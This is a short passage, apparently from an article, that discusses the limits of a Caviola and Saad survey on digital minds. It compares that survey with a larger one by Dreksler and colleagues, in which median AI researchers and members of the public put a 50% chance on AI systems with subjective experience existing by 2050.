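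Caviola and Saad say they probably recruited too many people who already considered digital minds likely or important. The 90% figure also doesn't measure support for computationalism, since someone who thinks consciousness requires special hardware could still give a high probability. For a broader sample, they point to a larger survey from the same year, in which Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues questioned AI researchers and members of the American public. The median respondent in each group gave a 50% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2050. This match suggests that technical knowledge of AI had little effect on the researchers' answers.
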